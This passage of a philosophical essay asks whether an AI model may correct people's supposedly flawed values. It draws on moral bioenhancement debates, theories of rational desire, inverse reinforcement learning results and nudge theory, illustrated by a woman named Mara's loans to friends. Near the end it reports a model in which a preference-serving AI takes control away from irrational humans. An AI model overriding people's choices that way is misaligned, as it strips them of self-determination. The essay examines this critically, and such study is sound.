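Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replied that the locked room comes from John Locke, who drew a different lesson from it. In Locke's version, a man stays voluntarily because he enjoys the company, but he is not at liberty to leave. In one of Harris's own cases, officials cancel your passport without telling you, and you happen never to travel. In another, the machine erases a man's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he dies before he has any occasion to speak it. Harris thinks both people have clearly lost something.

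Both sides can be right. A person can act freely without having an alternative, as in the locked room, and still lack a freedom worth having, as with the passport. A law-abiding citizen under the God Machine would deserve credit for her conduct, at least if she knew nothing of the machine, but she would also have lost an option. Few people would miss the option of committing murder, but the options of travelling abroad or lending money to a friend are worth having, and Frankfurt's argument gives no reason to care less about losing them.

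His argument also applies only to people whose decisions the machine never changes. When the machine changes a would-be murderer's mind, it produces his new decision, so by Persson and Savulescu's own test he earns no praise for sparing his victim. As the philosopher Robert Sparrow notes in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, they concede that making people act against their initial inclinations reduces their freedom. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, reports their claim that the absence of victims would outweigh any such loss.

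The argument may work only if even the people the machine never interferes with don't know about it. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, points out that people who know about the machine also know that they could not have committed a grave wrong. He argues that they then seem unable to praise themselves or anyone else for not committing one.

Sparrow thinks the machine takes away everyone's freedom altogether, even that of people it never interferes with. He relies on Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but he is not free, because the master could stop him at any time. The technique that stops murders could likewise control any other motive, so Sparrow concludes that the machine dominates all its subjects. Persson and Savulescu reject Harris's similar comparison with slavery. They liken the machine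 to a social contract, whose laws restrict citizens without enslaving them. But citizens can change their laws and remove the people who enforce them, so the comparison depends on whether anyone could change or remove the machine.

### Who could review the machine?

Harris asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu answer that a democratically elected assembly could do so regularly. The assembly would rule on borderline acts, and it would have more reason to forbid an act if people began to commit it often. But a black list would always include the killing and torture of innocent people who do not consent, and a white list of acts the machine must allow would always include certain other types of act. If members of the assembly were about to remove any of these acts from its list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu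 accept that this limits democracy, and they cite Hitler's rise to power in 1933 as proof that democracy is fallible.

Many constitutions also protect certain rights from an ordinary majority, but citizens can still campaign to amend the constitution, and anyone can read a court's reasons for striking down a law. Under the God Machine, members who found a mistake in the permanent lists would have their minds changed before they could correct it, and nobody would notice. The review would fail where a mistake was most serious. This may be tolerable for a black list that contains only acts like murder and torture, which hardly anyone wants to permit. It would be much worse for a list of choices thought to be bad for the people who make them, because that list would contain more mistakes.

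Harris also doubted that the machine would keep to its lists. He thought that any machine worthy of the name would have to think for itself, and might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation. It could then engineer future children to lack both, and those children would never know what they lacked.

Sparrow worries about the people in charge. If human beings are too flawed to handle the technology they already have, he sees no reason to trust them with one that rewrites motives, which a government could more easily use to make its citizens docile. He thinks a society would need strong democratic institutions and an educated public that respects rights before it could safely use this technology, and that a society with those advantages would probably not need it.

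### Removing an obstacle and adding a motive

The philosopher Thomas Douglas challenged Harris on different grounds. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011), he describes James, a judge who knows that his racist upbringing still biases him against African-American defendants. A drug would weaken the bias. Douglas thinks taking it would increase James's freedom to be moral, because it would remove something that interferes with his judgment, and he finds it hard to see how it would reduce James's freedom to be immoral. By contrast, he thinks that giving someone a powerful new desire to donate to charity might well restrict what he calls the person's true self. Savulescu makes a similar point in his interview with Protopapadakis, where he says that Ritalin gives people with ADHD more control over their impulses and so lets them hold out for larger rewards later.

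Mara could be like James if she lends because she dreads saying no, since relieving that dread would remove an obstacle to her own judgment. But she may lend out of loyalty, and weakening her loyalty would attack the judgment itself. Her payments are not enough to tell which of the two makes her lend. James also decides for himself whether to take the drug, and he has a reason for taking it that he already accepts.

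Douglas concedes that people with mistaken beliefs would aim such techniques at the wrong targets. Heinrich Himmler would have considered suppressing sympathy for Jews a moral improvement. In a 1969 book, the physiologist José Delgado hoped that electrical stimulation of the brain would produce a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months, other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots.

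Critics of these techniques need to explain why they are worse than influences that most people accept. Pugh draws on the philosopher Neil Levy's principle that we should judge an intervention by its benefits and drawbacks, not by whether it works through the brain or the surroundings. For a time, a naval correctional unit painted its holding cells a shade called Baker-Miller pink, because studies suggested that the colour calmed people, and violent confrontations became less common. Nobody reasoned with the prisoners or asked for their consent. If changing someone's motives without argument destroys something of supreme value, then so did the pink paint, which is hard to believe. If the freedom lost is worth less than that, preventing serious harm to others can outweigh it. Pugh thinks that objections based on freedom have trouble escaping this dilemma, but its second half applies only when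 there is harm to others to prevent.

Sparrow's answer draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Someone who teaches morality addresses a person who could in principle argue back, and has to be ready to justify what she teaches, whereas someone who alters another person's brain chemistry only has to make the alteration work. Sparrow thinks this difference matters even if both produce the same changes in the brain. On his view, an assistant that gives Mara reasons to lend less respects her freedom, while one that secretly adjusts her feelings reduces it, even if she would end up with the same savings. The pink paint didn't give the prisoners reasons either, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's view has to accept that they had grounds for complaint.

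Sparrow also objects to the term "moral enhancement". A sedative gas that stopped an assault would count as a moral enhancement if only better behaviour mattered, and whisky or ecstasy would count in the right circumstances if better feelings were enough. Many philosophers, especially Kantians, require a person to act for the right reasons, and to act differently when those reasons no longer apply. A drug that met this standard would have to make us "feel love only for what is worthy of love". Sparrow concludes that the term presupposes a contested account of morality that judges people mainly by results.

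In *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson accept that philosophers disagree about which actions and motives are right. But they point out that almost every ethical theory condemns killing an innocent person in ordinary circumstances, and that any plausible theory requires people to be able to act for the sake of others. This is a fair defence of a very short list of forbidden acts, but it does not support correcting Mara, because there is no comparable agreement about how much a person should give up for her friends.

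### Does the argument extend to a person's own good?

Savulescu and colleagues say their case for changing behaviour by biological means applies "also to improving prudential motivation" in health, where smoking and poor diet do much damage. They focus on morality because they consider it more important and more controversial.

Some of the reasoning about the God Machine also applies to Mara's assistant. If the assistant stood ready to block reckless loans and she never tried to make one, Frankfurt's argument implies that her prudence would be her own. But the assistant would have to act whenever a friend asked her for money. The God Machine can stay idle for most people because they have no wish to murder anyone, whereas flaws like Mara's affect people's choices every week. She would be like the would-be murderer whose mind the machine changes, a case Frankfurt's argument does not cover.

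Persson and Savulescu justify changing a would-be wrongdoer's mind by pointing to his victim, but Mara's lending has no victim. Their machine doesn't stop even petty theft. If a small loss that a thief inflicts on someone else doesn't justify interference, a small loss that Mara knowingly accepts hardly could.

A paternalist might answer that the victim is Mara herself, thirty years older and still paying rent. Sparrow takes seriously the idea that one self can wrong another. He says that when people drug themselves into behaving better, the worst that happens is that an earlier self tyrannises over a later one, and he thinks they have a right to do this within limits. But unlike a murder victim, who gets nothing from the murder, the older Mara would have the friendships that the loans helped to keep. If the assistant had intervened, she would have lived through thirty years of interference.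 Whether the trade was worth it for Mara depends on how much she cares about houses and friends, and the assistant would be deciding that for her.

Some people do themselves far more harm than Mara does. As stated, Persson and Savulescu's principle requires only that interference prevent something worse than itself, and a person's own death might qualify. But all their examples are things one person does to another, and their black list protects only people who do not consent. Savulescu told Protopapadakis that choosing a gruelling marathon is "entirely different" from being forced to run on a treadmill. Anyone using the principle against a competent adult would have to show that a harm she chooses is as bad as the same harm inflicted on her.

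A paternalist could try to avoid that burden by denying that she really chose it. Savulescu generally ranks autonomy above well-being, but he counts a decision as autonomous only if it is rational, fully informed and based on a vivid imagination of all the relevant alternatives. Few everyday decisions meet this standard, so it would be a poor test of which decisions to protect from interference. Savulescu does not propose using it that way, and he says in the same interview that people should decide for themselves how much suffering they experience.

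Harris gives a wholly self-regarding case. Many seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. He imagines the God Machine secretly replacing the pills with sugar, and says this is just the sort of thing it would do. Under Persson and Savulescu's rules it would not, because only the patient could die, and the patient consents. A machine built to protect people from themselves might well do it. Most of the patients might never reach for the pills, and by the reasoning of the locked room they would go on living freely. But they would have lost the power to decide when and how to die, and would still be counting on it.

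## When is a disposition flawed, and when is it only different?

An AI that overrode people's values for their own good would need a way to tell which of their dispositions are flawed. A disposition can be flawed in at least five senses: it rests on a false belief, it conflicts with the person's other aims, she doesn't endorse it, it comes from deprivation or manipulation, or it aims at something not worth wanting. An assistant that calls Mara's generosity a flaw could mean any of these, and each needs its own test.

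### Mistakes about the facts

The obvious way to test whether a desire depends on a false belief is to give the person the facts and see whether the desire remains. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would remain after the person had repeatedly and vividly pictured the relevant information, and irrational if it would disappear. He named this procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", though a person can do it without a therapist. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt excluded anything that might introduce someone else's values, including the prestige of a speaker, evaluative language, rewards and artificially induced feelings.

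The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a more demanding test in 1986. On his view, something is good for a person if a fully informed and fully rational version of her would want her actual self to want it. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help, and would want the actual Lonnie to want those instead.

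The two tests differ over which facts count. Brandt admitted only logic, the accepted science of the person's day and claims supported by publicly accessible evidence, according to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). Suppose one of Mara's friends has secretly decided never to repay her and has left no trace of the decision. Her wish to lend to him could survive Brandt's test, but Railton's would show that it is a mistake. An assistant could come close to running Brandt's test, but nobody has the knowledge that Railton's requires. Murphy (1999) reports David Sobel's further worry that a full-information test removes limitations that help shape our capacity to value things. For example, someone who knew in advance how every friendship would turn out might have no use for trust.

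Vividness causes more trouble. An assistant could show Mara a graph of her shrinking savings every morning, or a photograph of the friend who kept her flat. Both are accurate, but they would push her in opposite directions. Brandt would have her picture both, but he gives no obvious way to make a number as vivid as a face. Loeb (1995) argues that tests of this kind depend only on what the facts cause a person to want, and so miss the intuition behind the tests, which is that information improves our desires.

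Facts also fail to dislodge some desires that seem plainly flawed. Sennett describes a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger to himself, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Brandt's test counts both desires as rational because they survive the information. Brandt accepted this result for desires learned so firmly in early life that nothing can extinguish them. Sennett instead suggests adding a third category, on which a desire is irrational if the facts weaken it, rational if they create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they don't change it. A preference for chess over football would then be non-rational, and so neither a flaw nor an achievement.

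It is also unclear how an outsider could know what a better-informed person would want. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. If only David's ideal self can know whether he would want to go, an observer can't use the test. An observer could rely on David's present love of music, but that approach would miss people who have never heard any and would come to adore it. If the observer relies instead on the tastes of the music lover David might become, it is hard to see why those tastes should bind David now. The philosopher Connie Rosati held, in Norlin's summary (1995), that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An assistant that claims to speak for a fully informed Mara has to show that this imagined woman still cares about the things Mara cares about.

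### Conflicting aims and traits a person disowns

Mara's lending conflicts with her plan to buy a house. But a test for conflict shows only that she can't have everything she wants. It gives no reason to call her generosity flawed rather than her wish for a house. Asking which disposition better serves her stated goals would settle this only if those goals outranked her other values. The conflict test also implies that a miser who wants only money has no flaw, because his aims are consistent. People who care about several things will always have some conflict among their aims, and removing it may be worse for them than living with it.

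The endorsement test gives Mara's own judgment more weight. It classes a disposition as flawed if she would rather not have it, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict would rather not have his craving. However, people can disown their best traits. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and condemns himself for it, because the adults around him have taught him that this is theft. The endorsement test would therefore class his sympathy for Jim as a flaw.

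The test fails when someone has implanted the endorsement. An assistant that made Mara thrifty could also make her ashamed of her old generosity, and her thrift would then pass the test. Even without such interference, endorsement can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions.

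### Wishes that hardship or manipulation has shaped

The philosopher John Christman added a historical test to deal with implanted approval. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not reject it after reflecting on how she came to have it, provided that nothing has distorted her reflection. If Mara learned how her assistant had made her thrifty and was furious, her thrift would fail the test. If the assistant had also made her calm about its methods, her thrift would fail only if that calm counted as a distortion, and she could not tell by reflecting whether her reflection was distorted.

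Deprivation can shape a person's wishes even when nobody is manipulating them. The social theorist Jon Elster called the result an adaptive preference, and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, and argues that it does so through covert influence, which works only while the person is unaware of it. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he recognised that he despised them only because they were out of reach. A dancer who injures her knee and deliberately takes up painting has also adapted to her options, but she knows why she did it, so the influence on her isn't covert.

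In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes asking women in a poor part of India what a government programme had changed most in their lives. They answered, "We are cleaner now." The programme had made them dissatisfied with conditions they used to accept. Nussbaum argues that habit, fear, low expectations and injustice can deform people's wishes for their own lives, so a theory that treats all existing preferences as equally good can't criticise the conditions that produced them.

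Discounting a wish because of its history is risky, because everyone's wishes have a history and critics tend to inspect those of people unlike themselves. Hardship may have lowered a poor woman's hopes, but wealth may have inflated a banker's. A monk grew up among believers who steered him away from other ways of life, and an atheist's parents may have steered him away from religion. If a suspicious history were enough to discount a wish, the poor and the devout would lose much of their say over their own lives. Terlazzo objects that Nussbaum's account shows people one kind of respect they are owed but denies them another. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns more generally that stricter conditions on which desires count will encourage policies that override people's actual desires.

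A poor woman who asks for little may want a great deal but know that she won't get it. An outsider who takes her modest requests for her wishes, and concludes that her values are flawed, is mistaken about her. If she does seem to have adapted her wishes to her circumstances, the safer response is to make the missing option available and see whether she takes it. The women in Nussbaum's example could say what cleanliness meant to them once they had it. An assistant that assumed they wanted it and forced it on them would not have learned whether they did.

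### Can an ultimate aim be mistaken?

An ultimate aim is something a person wants for its own sake. Whether such an aim can be mistaken is a question in metaethics, which studies what value judgments are and whether anything makes them true. David Hume thought that reason can fault a desire only if it rests on a false supposition or leads the person to choose means that won't achieve her end. Without such an error, he held, reason can't object even to someone who would let the whole world be destroyed to spare his finger a scratch. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare sets this passage beside Brandt's theory.

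Derek Parfit challenged Hume's view with an imaginary man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he picks effective means to what he wants, so Hume has no grounds to criticise him. Parfit thought his preference was irrational all the same. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared him to real people who put off an ordeal although they know the delay will make it worse. The delay, he said, won't make the pain any less painful or "any less ours".

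The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts her point that if his attitude changes at midnight, and he then minds the pain, his earlier selves are in effect at war with his Tuesday self, because they try to make sure it suffers. On this reading, he may seem irrational partly because of this conflict rather than because of his aim. If he didn't mind the pain even while it lasted, it would be hard to say what he was losing.

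If Hume is right, an AI can find errors only in what people believe and in how they pursue their aims. Mara's assistant may tell her that a friend is unlikely to repay her, or that the loans will delay the house by six years. If she accepts this and still lends because she values the friendship for its own sake, she has made no error, and her priorities only differ from those the assistant expected. If Parfit is right, she could still be mistaken about how much friendship is worth, and an AI might discover it, though a good record of forecasting repayments would not show that it had. Parfit's case persuades people because almost everyone thinks that agony matters on Tuesdays, but an AI that found an unexpected error in someone's ultimate aims could not appeal to such agreement.

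A view between these two, which *On the limits of idealized values* calls idealizing subjectivism, holds that a person's values depend on the attitudes she herself would have after some improvement. Its defenders disagree about which improvement counts. The essay lists full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, the removal of biases, and a long process of argument or bargaining among different perspectives. Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on people's extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, is a version of this view. On any version, an AI can show that Mara is mistaken about her values only relative to one kind of improvement, and she might be right relative to another.

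The philosopher David Enoch doubted that this middle position is stable. Cleaning a watch can make it more accurate because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, cleaning it would be pointless. In the same way, he argued, correcting people's desires makes sense only if there is something independent of those desires to get right. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream tasting. A careful tester has people cleanse their palates and varies the order of the flavours so that each person reacts to what the ice cream really tastes like. She can do this without believing that there is a correct favourite.

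Sobel's answer explains how an assistant could better inform Mara without assuming it knows what she ought to want, but it doesn't justify skipping the tasting and telling her the result.

### Why behaviour alone can't show the flaw

All of these tests depend on what the person wants, and an assistant usually has to work that out from what she does. Methods from inverse reinforcement learning take a record of behaviour and look for the rewards, or values, that the person seems to be pursuing. Most assume that people pursue their values fairly well, which is in doubt when an assistant suspects a flaw.

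Armstrong and Mindermann removed that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation by how much she values it, and a "planner" *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour *p*(*R*) and wants to recover *p* and *R* separately. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the rewards and produce the behaviour anyway.

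Suppose Mara plays chess every Sunday with Leo, a friend's seven-year-old son, and keeps losing. In one game, Leo leaves his queen undefended. Mara can take it and win, or leave it and lose, and she leaves it. The table shows how much she values each move.

| What Mara wants | Taking the queen | Leaving it | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win | +1 | −1 | Overlooks undefended queens | Leaves it |
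| To let Leo win | −1 | +1 | Picks the best move for her aim | Leaves it |
| To win | +1 | −1 | Picks the worst move for her aim | Leaves it |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Leaves the queen whatever she wants | Leaves it |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | 0 | +1 | Picks the best move for her aim | Leaves it |

All five explanations predict the same move. The two natural ones are that she wants to win but plays poorly, and that she wants to lose out of kindness. A chess tutor would help her in the first case, but in the second the tutor would be correcting something she does on purpose.

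Watching more games can't show whether she lets Leo win or wants to win every game and plays badly against children, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. If she beats adults every Thursday, most people would conclude that she lets Leo win, since they assume that adults don't lose their skill when they play a child. That assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the record of her games.

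When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann applied this principle too, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so "wants Leo to win and chooses well" is about as simple an explanation as "wants to win and chooses as badly as possible." In general, simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

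The empty explanations in the last two rows do even better. Any explanation that predicts Mara's behaviour can be used to generate it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates that behaviour. Each empty explanation is that program plus a line or two, so it is close to the shortest possible length. Realistic explanations are probably longer because they have to specify her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to include such facts. Their proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Someone could design a language in which the right answer was shortest, but only if they already knew the right answer.

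They connect the result with Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. An observer needs some "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable conduct. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must share many of these assumptions, though the assumptions also vary between and within cultures. Without them, an AI can't rule out that, whatever it does, the person's values make the resulting loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

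Looking inside the person might help where behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who bets against Bob at poker either to take his money or to flatter him by losing. If she calculates her chances from the cards and bets when she expects to win, she wants his money. If she bets because Bob's manner suggests he has the stronger hand, she wants to flatter him. But this test works only if the observer has correctly identified which part of her thinking estimates her chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. A reader named Veedrac objected that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who is competently losing from one who is incompetently trying to win. Armstrong (2019) replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose to adopt, not a fact about the world. Anyone who thinks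 Mara really wants Leo to win, whatever observers make of her, will reject this reply but still has to explain how observers could find out.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Researchers can infer people's values from their choices by adding assumptions. The most common is that people choose somewhat randomly but make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. On that assumption, Mara must want to lose to Leo, because a player trying to win would take the queen at least sometimes. But the method would give the same result for a player who wants to win and always overlooks queens. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's errors are often systematic, and such errors distort the inference.

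Another approach is to assume what a person values and infer the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a game, who earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Taking that reward as known makes it easier to work out what the player believes. Applied to Mara, this approach would treat her losses as a measure of how badly she plays, but only because it had left kindness out of her assumed values.

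Researchers can also specify only part of the reward in advance. When a person has four possible actions, her choices supply only three independent numbers, because the four probabilities must add up to one, but there are four rewards to find. If researchers already know one of the rewards, the person's beliefs, and how much she discounts the future, they can calculate the other three rewards.

Work on biased people makes more specific assumptions about how they think. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes that people plan with a simplified picture of the world because their attention is limited, and estimates their biases within that model. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which studies how much people care about others' payoffs, concludes that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself". This is consistent with Armstrong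 and Mindermann's proof that behaviour can't reveal the planner, which turns values into choices, because the paper starts with a model of the planner.

Some people choose badly only because they are still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film viewer who tries many genres before finding that she likes thrillers. If an observer assumes only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can find her best option by guessing whatever she chose last. But it has no general way to learn how strongly she prefers that option, because for any method there is some viewer about whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to time. The observer can learn the strengths of her preferences if it also assumes that her estimates of each option become accurate and that she chooses according to them in a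 known, slightly random way. In both models, the person eventually chooses well or nearly so. This suits the film viewer but excludes the lasting flaw that an assistant might attribute to Mara.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer could detect such a lasting bias. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the outcomes, while the observer sees only the choices. One kind of user misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate. If an option succeeds with probability *μ*, and the user registers a success as a success with probability *u* and a failure as a success with probability *v*, the option seems to succeed with probability *uμ* + *v*(1 − *μ*). Suppose a friend repays Mara half the time, and she remembers every repayment but also remembers one unpaid loan in five as repaid. He seems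 to her to repay 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6), so she will lend to him exactly as an accurate person would lend to a friend who really repaid 60% of the time.

Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only choices cannot tell two such users apart, however many choices it sees. In their simulations, trained classifiers did no better than chance, but an observer that could also see the outcomes learned to distinguish the users. Mara's assistant sees her bank account, so it could discover that she misremembers repayments. But no account records what a friendship is worth to her, so the problem remains for her choices about friendship.

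An observer can sometimes expose a bias by experiment. Someone with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes, will keep choosing an option after it starts failing every time, whereas an unbiased learner will soon give it up. Biechy and colleagues let the observer force failures. It could then reliably tell the two types apart within 16 rounds if it could force the user to keep choosing the option, and within 27 if it couldn't. The method can fail completely for a user who misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate. Whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias is an open question. Biechy and colleagues didn't test human users, and they say that even 16 staged failures would be far too disruptive in practice. They also think that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited and that any such test needs the person's consent.

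The assistant could also ask Mara whether she lets Leo win. This assumes that she knows her own motives and reports them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of self-assessment because it shifts with circumstances, but asking at least gives her the chance to correct the assistant's interpretation before it acts.

That chance matters because a diagnosis of irrationality can be used to justify taking over. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann model an AI that can override a person's behaviour. They define an override as putting her in a situation where her conduct serves her values badly. Because the model has no natural default, failing to make her perfectly rational also counts as an override. If she is less than fully rational, the AI always calculates that it does better by replacing her conduct. They conclude that a robot serving human preferences as well as possible "would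 take control away from an irrational human", and they acknowledge that their model leaves out mental integrity and self-determination. If an assistant mistook Mara's kindness for poor play and started choosing her moves, it would beat Leo every Sunday even though she wants him to win.

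## Should correctness be judged by how well people reach their stated goals?

An assistant that can't infer Mara's values from her behaviour could go by what she says instead. She has said that she wants a house. Under the efficiency standard, a disposition is correct to the extent that it measurably helps a person reach her stated goals. People who accept this standard can quickly answer the claim that Mara has a right to her flaws. They can say that her generosity is a flaw by her own measure, so correcting it would not impose anyone else's values on her.

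### The case for the standard

Some psychologists of reasoning define rationality this way. Jonathan Baron's textbook *Thinking and Deciding* counts thinking as rational when it helps people achieve their goals. Keith Stanovich, who studies why intelligent people reason badly, uses the term "instrumental rationality" for acting to get what you most want with the resources you have. Both definitions, like Hume's view of reason, let an observer criticise a person's thinking without criticising her goals.

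The standard also has practical advantages. People who disagree about what makes a good life can still agree on whether Mara has saved 50,000. She can check the sums herself, which she couldn't do if the assistant merely told her she lacked prudence. The assistant can't call a trait a flaw just because the company that built it dislikes the trait. It has to show that the trait keeps her from something she asked for, so the same generosity wouldn't count as a flaw in someone who didn't want a house.

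The best-known policy version comes from *Nudge* (2008), in which Thaler and Sunstein say their proposals should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden quotes Thaler's later protest that critics kept overlooking this clause. Thaler said he and Sunstein had no interest in telling people what to do and only wanted to reduce "what people would themselves call errors".

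### What fifteen months prove

Suppose Mara needs 50,000 for her house and could save 10,000 a year, but loses 2,000 a year on loans that friends don't repay. Without the loans, she would have the money in 5 years (50,000 ÷ 10,000). With them, she saves 8,000 a year and needs 6.25 years (50,000 ÷ 8,000), which is fifteen months longer. By then she will have lost 12,500 on the loans, the same amount she could have saved in those fifteen months without them.

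Her lending delays the house, but the length of the delay depends on what she would otherwise do with the money. The calculation assumes she would save all of it. If she would spend half of it on holidays, she would save 9,000 a year without the loans and need about 5.6 years, so the lending would account for about eight months of her wait.

Even if the full fifteen months are right, they measure only what Mara gives up by being generous. Suppose she also wants to be someone her friends can turn to, but has never told the assistant. If she had stated only that goal, the assistant could have used the same bank records to conclude that she was too thrifty, because she keeps 8,000 a year that her friends could use. Whether her generosity counted as a flaw would depend on which goal she happened to mention.

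People also tend to mention the goals they need help with. Mara asked about a house because she doesn't have one, and had no reason to mention being a good friend because she already is one. An assistant that counted only her stated goals would tend to sacrifice the parts of her life that were going well to fix the parts that weren't.

The figure can still be useful to her. She may have assumed that the loans delayed her by a month or two, and she may lend less when she learns the actual delay.

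### Asking for the missing goals

A defender of the standard can reply that an incomplete list calls for more questions. The assistant could ask Mara what else she wants and how much longer she would wait for the house so she could keep helping her friends. Suppose she says a year. She would then need to save about 8,333 a year for 6 years, so she can afford to lose about 1,667 a year on loans. By her own priorities, she is lending about 333 a year too much. This answers the objection well and is more useful to Mara than a verdict on her character.

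It works if she has a settled view about the trade-off. But she may never have weighed friendship against months of delay, and she may give one answer on payday and another after a friend has called in tears. The assistant would then have to decide which answer to use. Thaler and Sunstein faced the same problem, because what people judge to be good for them often depends on how and when someone asks.

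### "As judged by themselves"

Sugden argued that *Nudge* switches between two meanings of the clause "as judged by themselves". In the first, a person's judgment is what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Economists call such hypothetical choices latent preferences. In the second, her judgment is one she actually holds but fails to act on.

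The second reading fits a dinner party that Thaler describes. He noticed his guests were filling up on cashew nuts, so he moved the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him. They had wanted to stop eating but couldn't while the nuts were in front of them. Only the first reading fits a man Sugden calls Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years, believing that he eats sensibly. An expert may be right that Bill is harming his heart, but Bill doesn't call his diet an error. Sugden concluded that if the clause covers Bill, it no longer answers the charge of paternalism, and that if it covers only people like the guests, it can't justify most of the policies in the book.

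Sugden suspected that few people are like the guests. He imagined asking Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer who knows what dieticians recommend, why she chooses cake over fruit. She could say that she means to resist and can't. But she could also say that she enjoys sweet food and doesn't want to live to a great age, that she will eat better in a few years, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that experts keep changing their minds. Several of these answers may rest on bad reasoning, but she admits a failure only in the first. Jane might even say that she breaks her resolutions when she feels like it because she doesn't believe in being obsessive about them. Sugden pointed out that someone can want to be spontaneous.

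Mara could give a similar range of answers about her loans. The assistant can fairly say she has a problem by her own account if she says she promises herself every month to stop and never manages it, but not if she says friends matter more than a date on a calendar.

Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), a reply to Sugden, divides the cases into three groups. In the first, people know what they want and a nudge helps them get it. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so he welcomes text reminders from his doctor. In the second, people know that they lack self-control. Joan, a student, wants to drink less but finds it hard, and she cuts down after her university tells her that most students drink very little. Sunstein thought that both groups were large. When he asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid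 tasks, whether they had any self-control issue, 70% said they did.

In the third group, the nudge itself produces the preference. Mary is happy with a cheap health plan because her employer enrolled her in it, and would have been equally happy with an expensive one. Thomas has an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Either way he accepts the advice. Sunstein conceded that the clause doesn't pick out a single answer here and that someone has to ask directly what makes people's lives go better. He thought the clause still ruled some options out, since a nudge that left people unhappy with the result would fail its test.

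Sugden (2017) replied in a second paper, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, that a nudge changes the setting in which a person judges and doesn't replace an old preference with a new one. Thomas may agree to the operation in the doctor's office, then read a website that stresses the risks shortly before surgery and wish he had refused. His judgment depends on the setting, so it can't determine which setting he should judge in.

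Sugden also criticised Sunstein's survey for asking about any problem of self-control, large or small, in any part of life, and for opening with the words "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He preferred to count how many people restrict their own choices when given the means. A British betting firm let its 2.7 million online users lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period, and they were locking about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. Even if no customer did this twice, the total over a year would be nearly 6%, far below 70%, although many customers may have had no gambling problem and so no reason to lock their accounts.

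Sugden's test would suit an AI assistant well. The assistant could offer Mara a monthly limit on loans and see whether she switched it on. Her acceptance would be better evidence than her answer to a general question about self-control.

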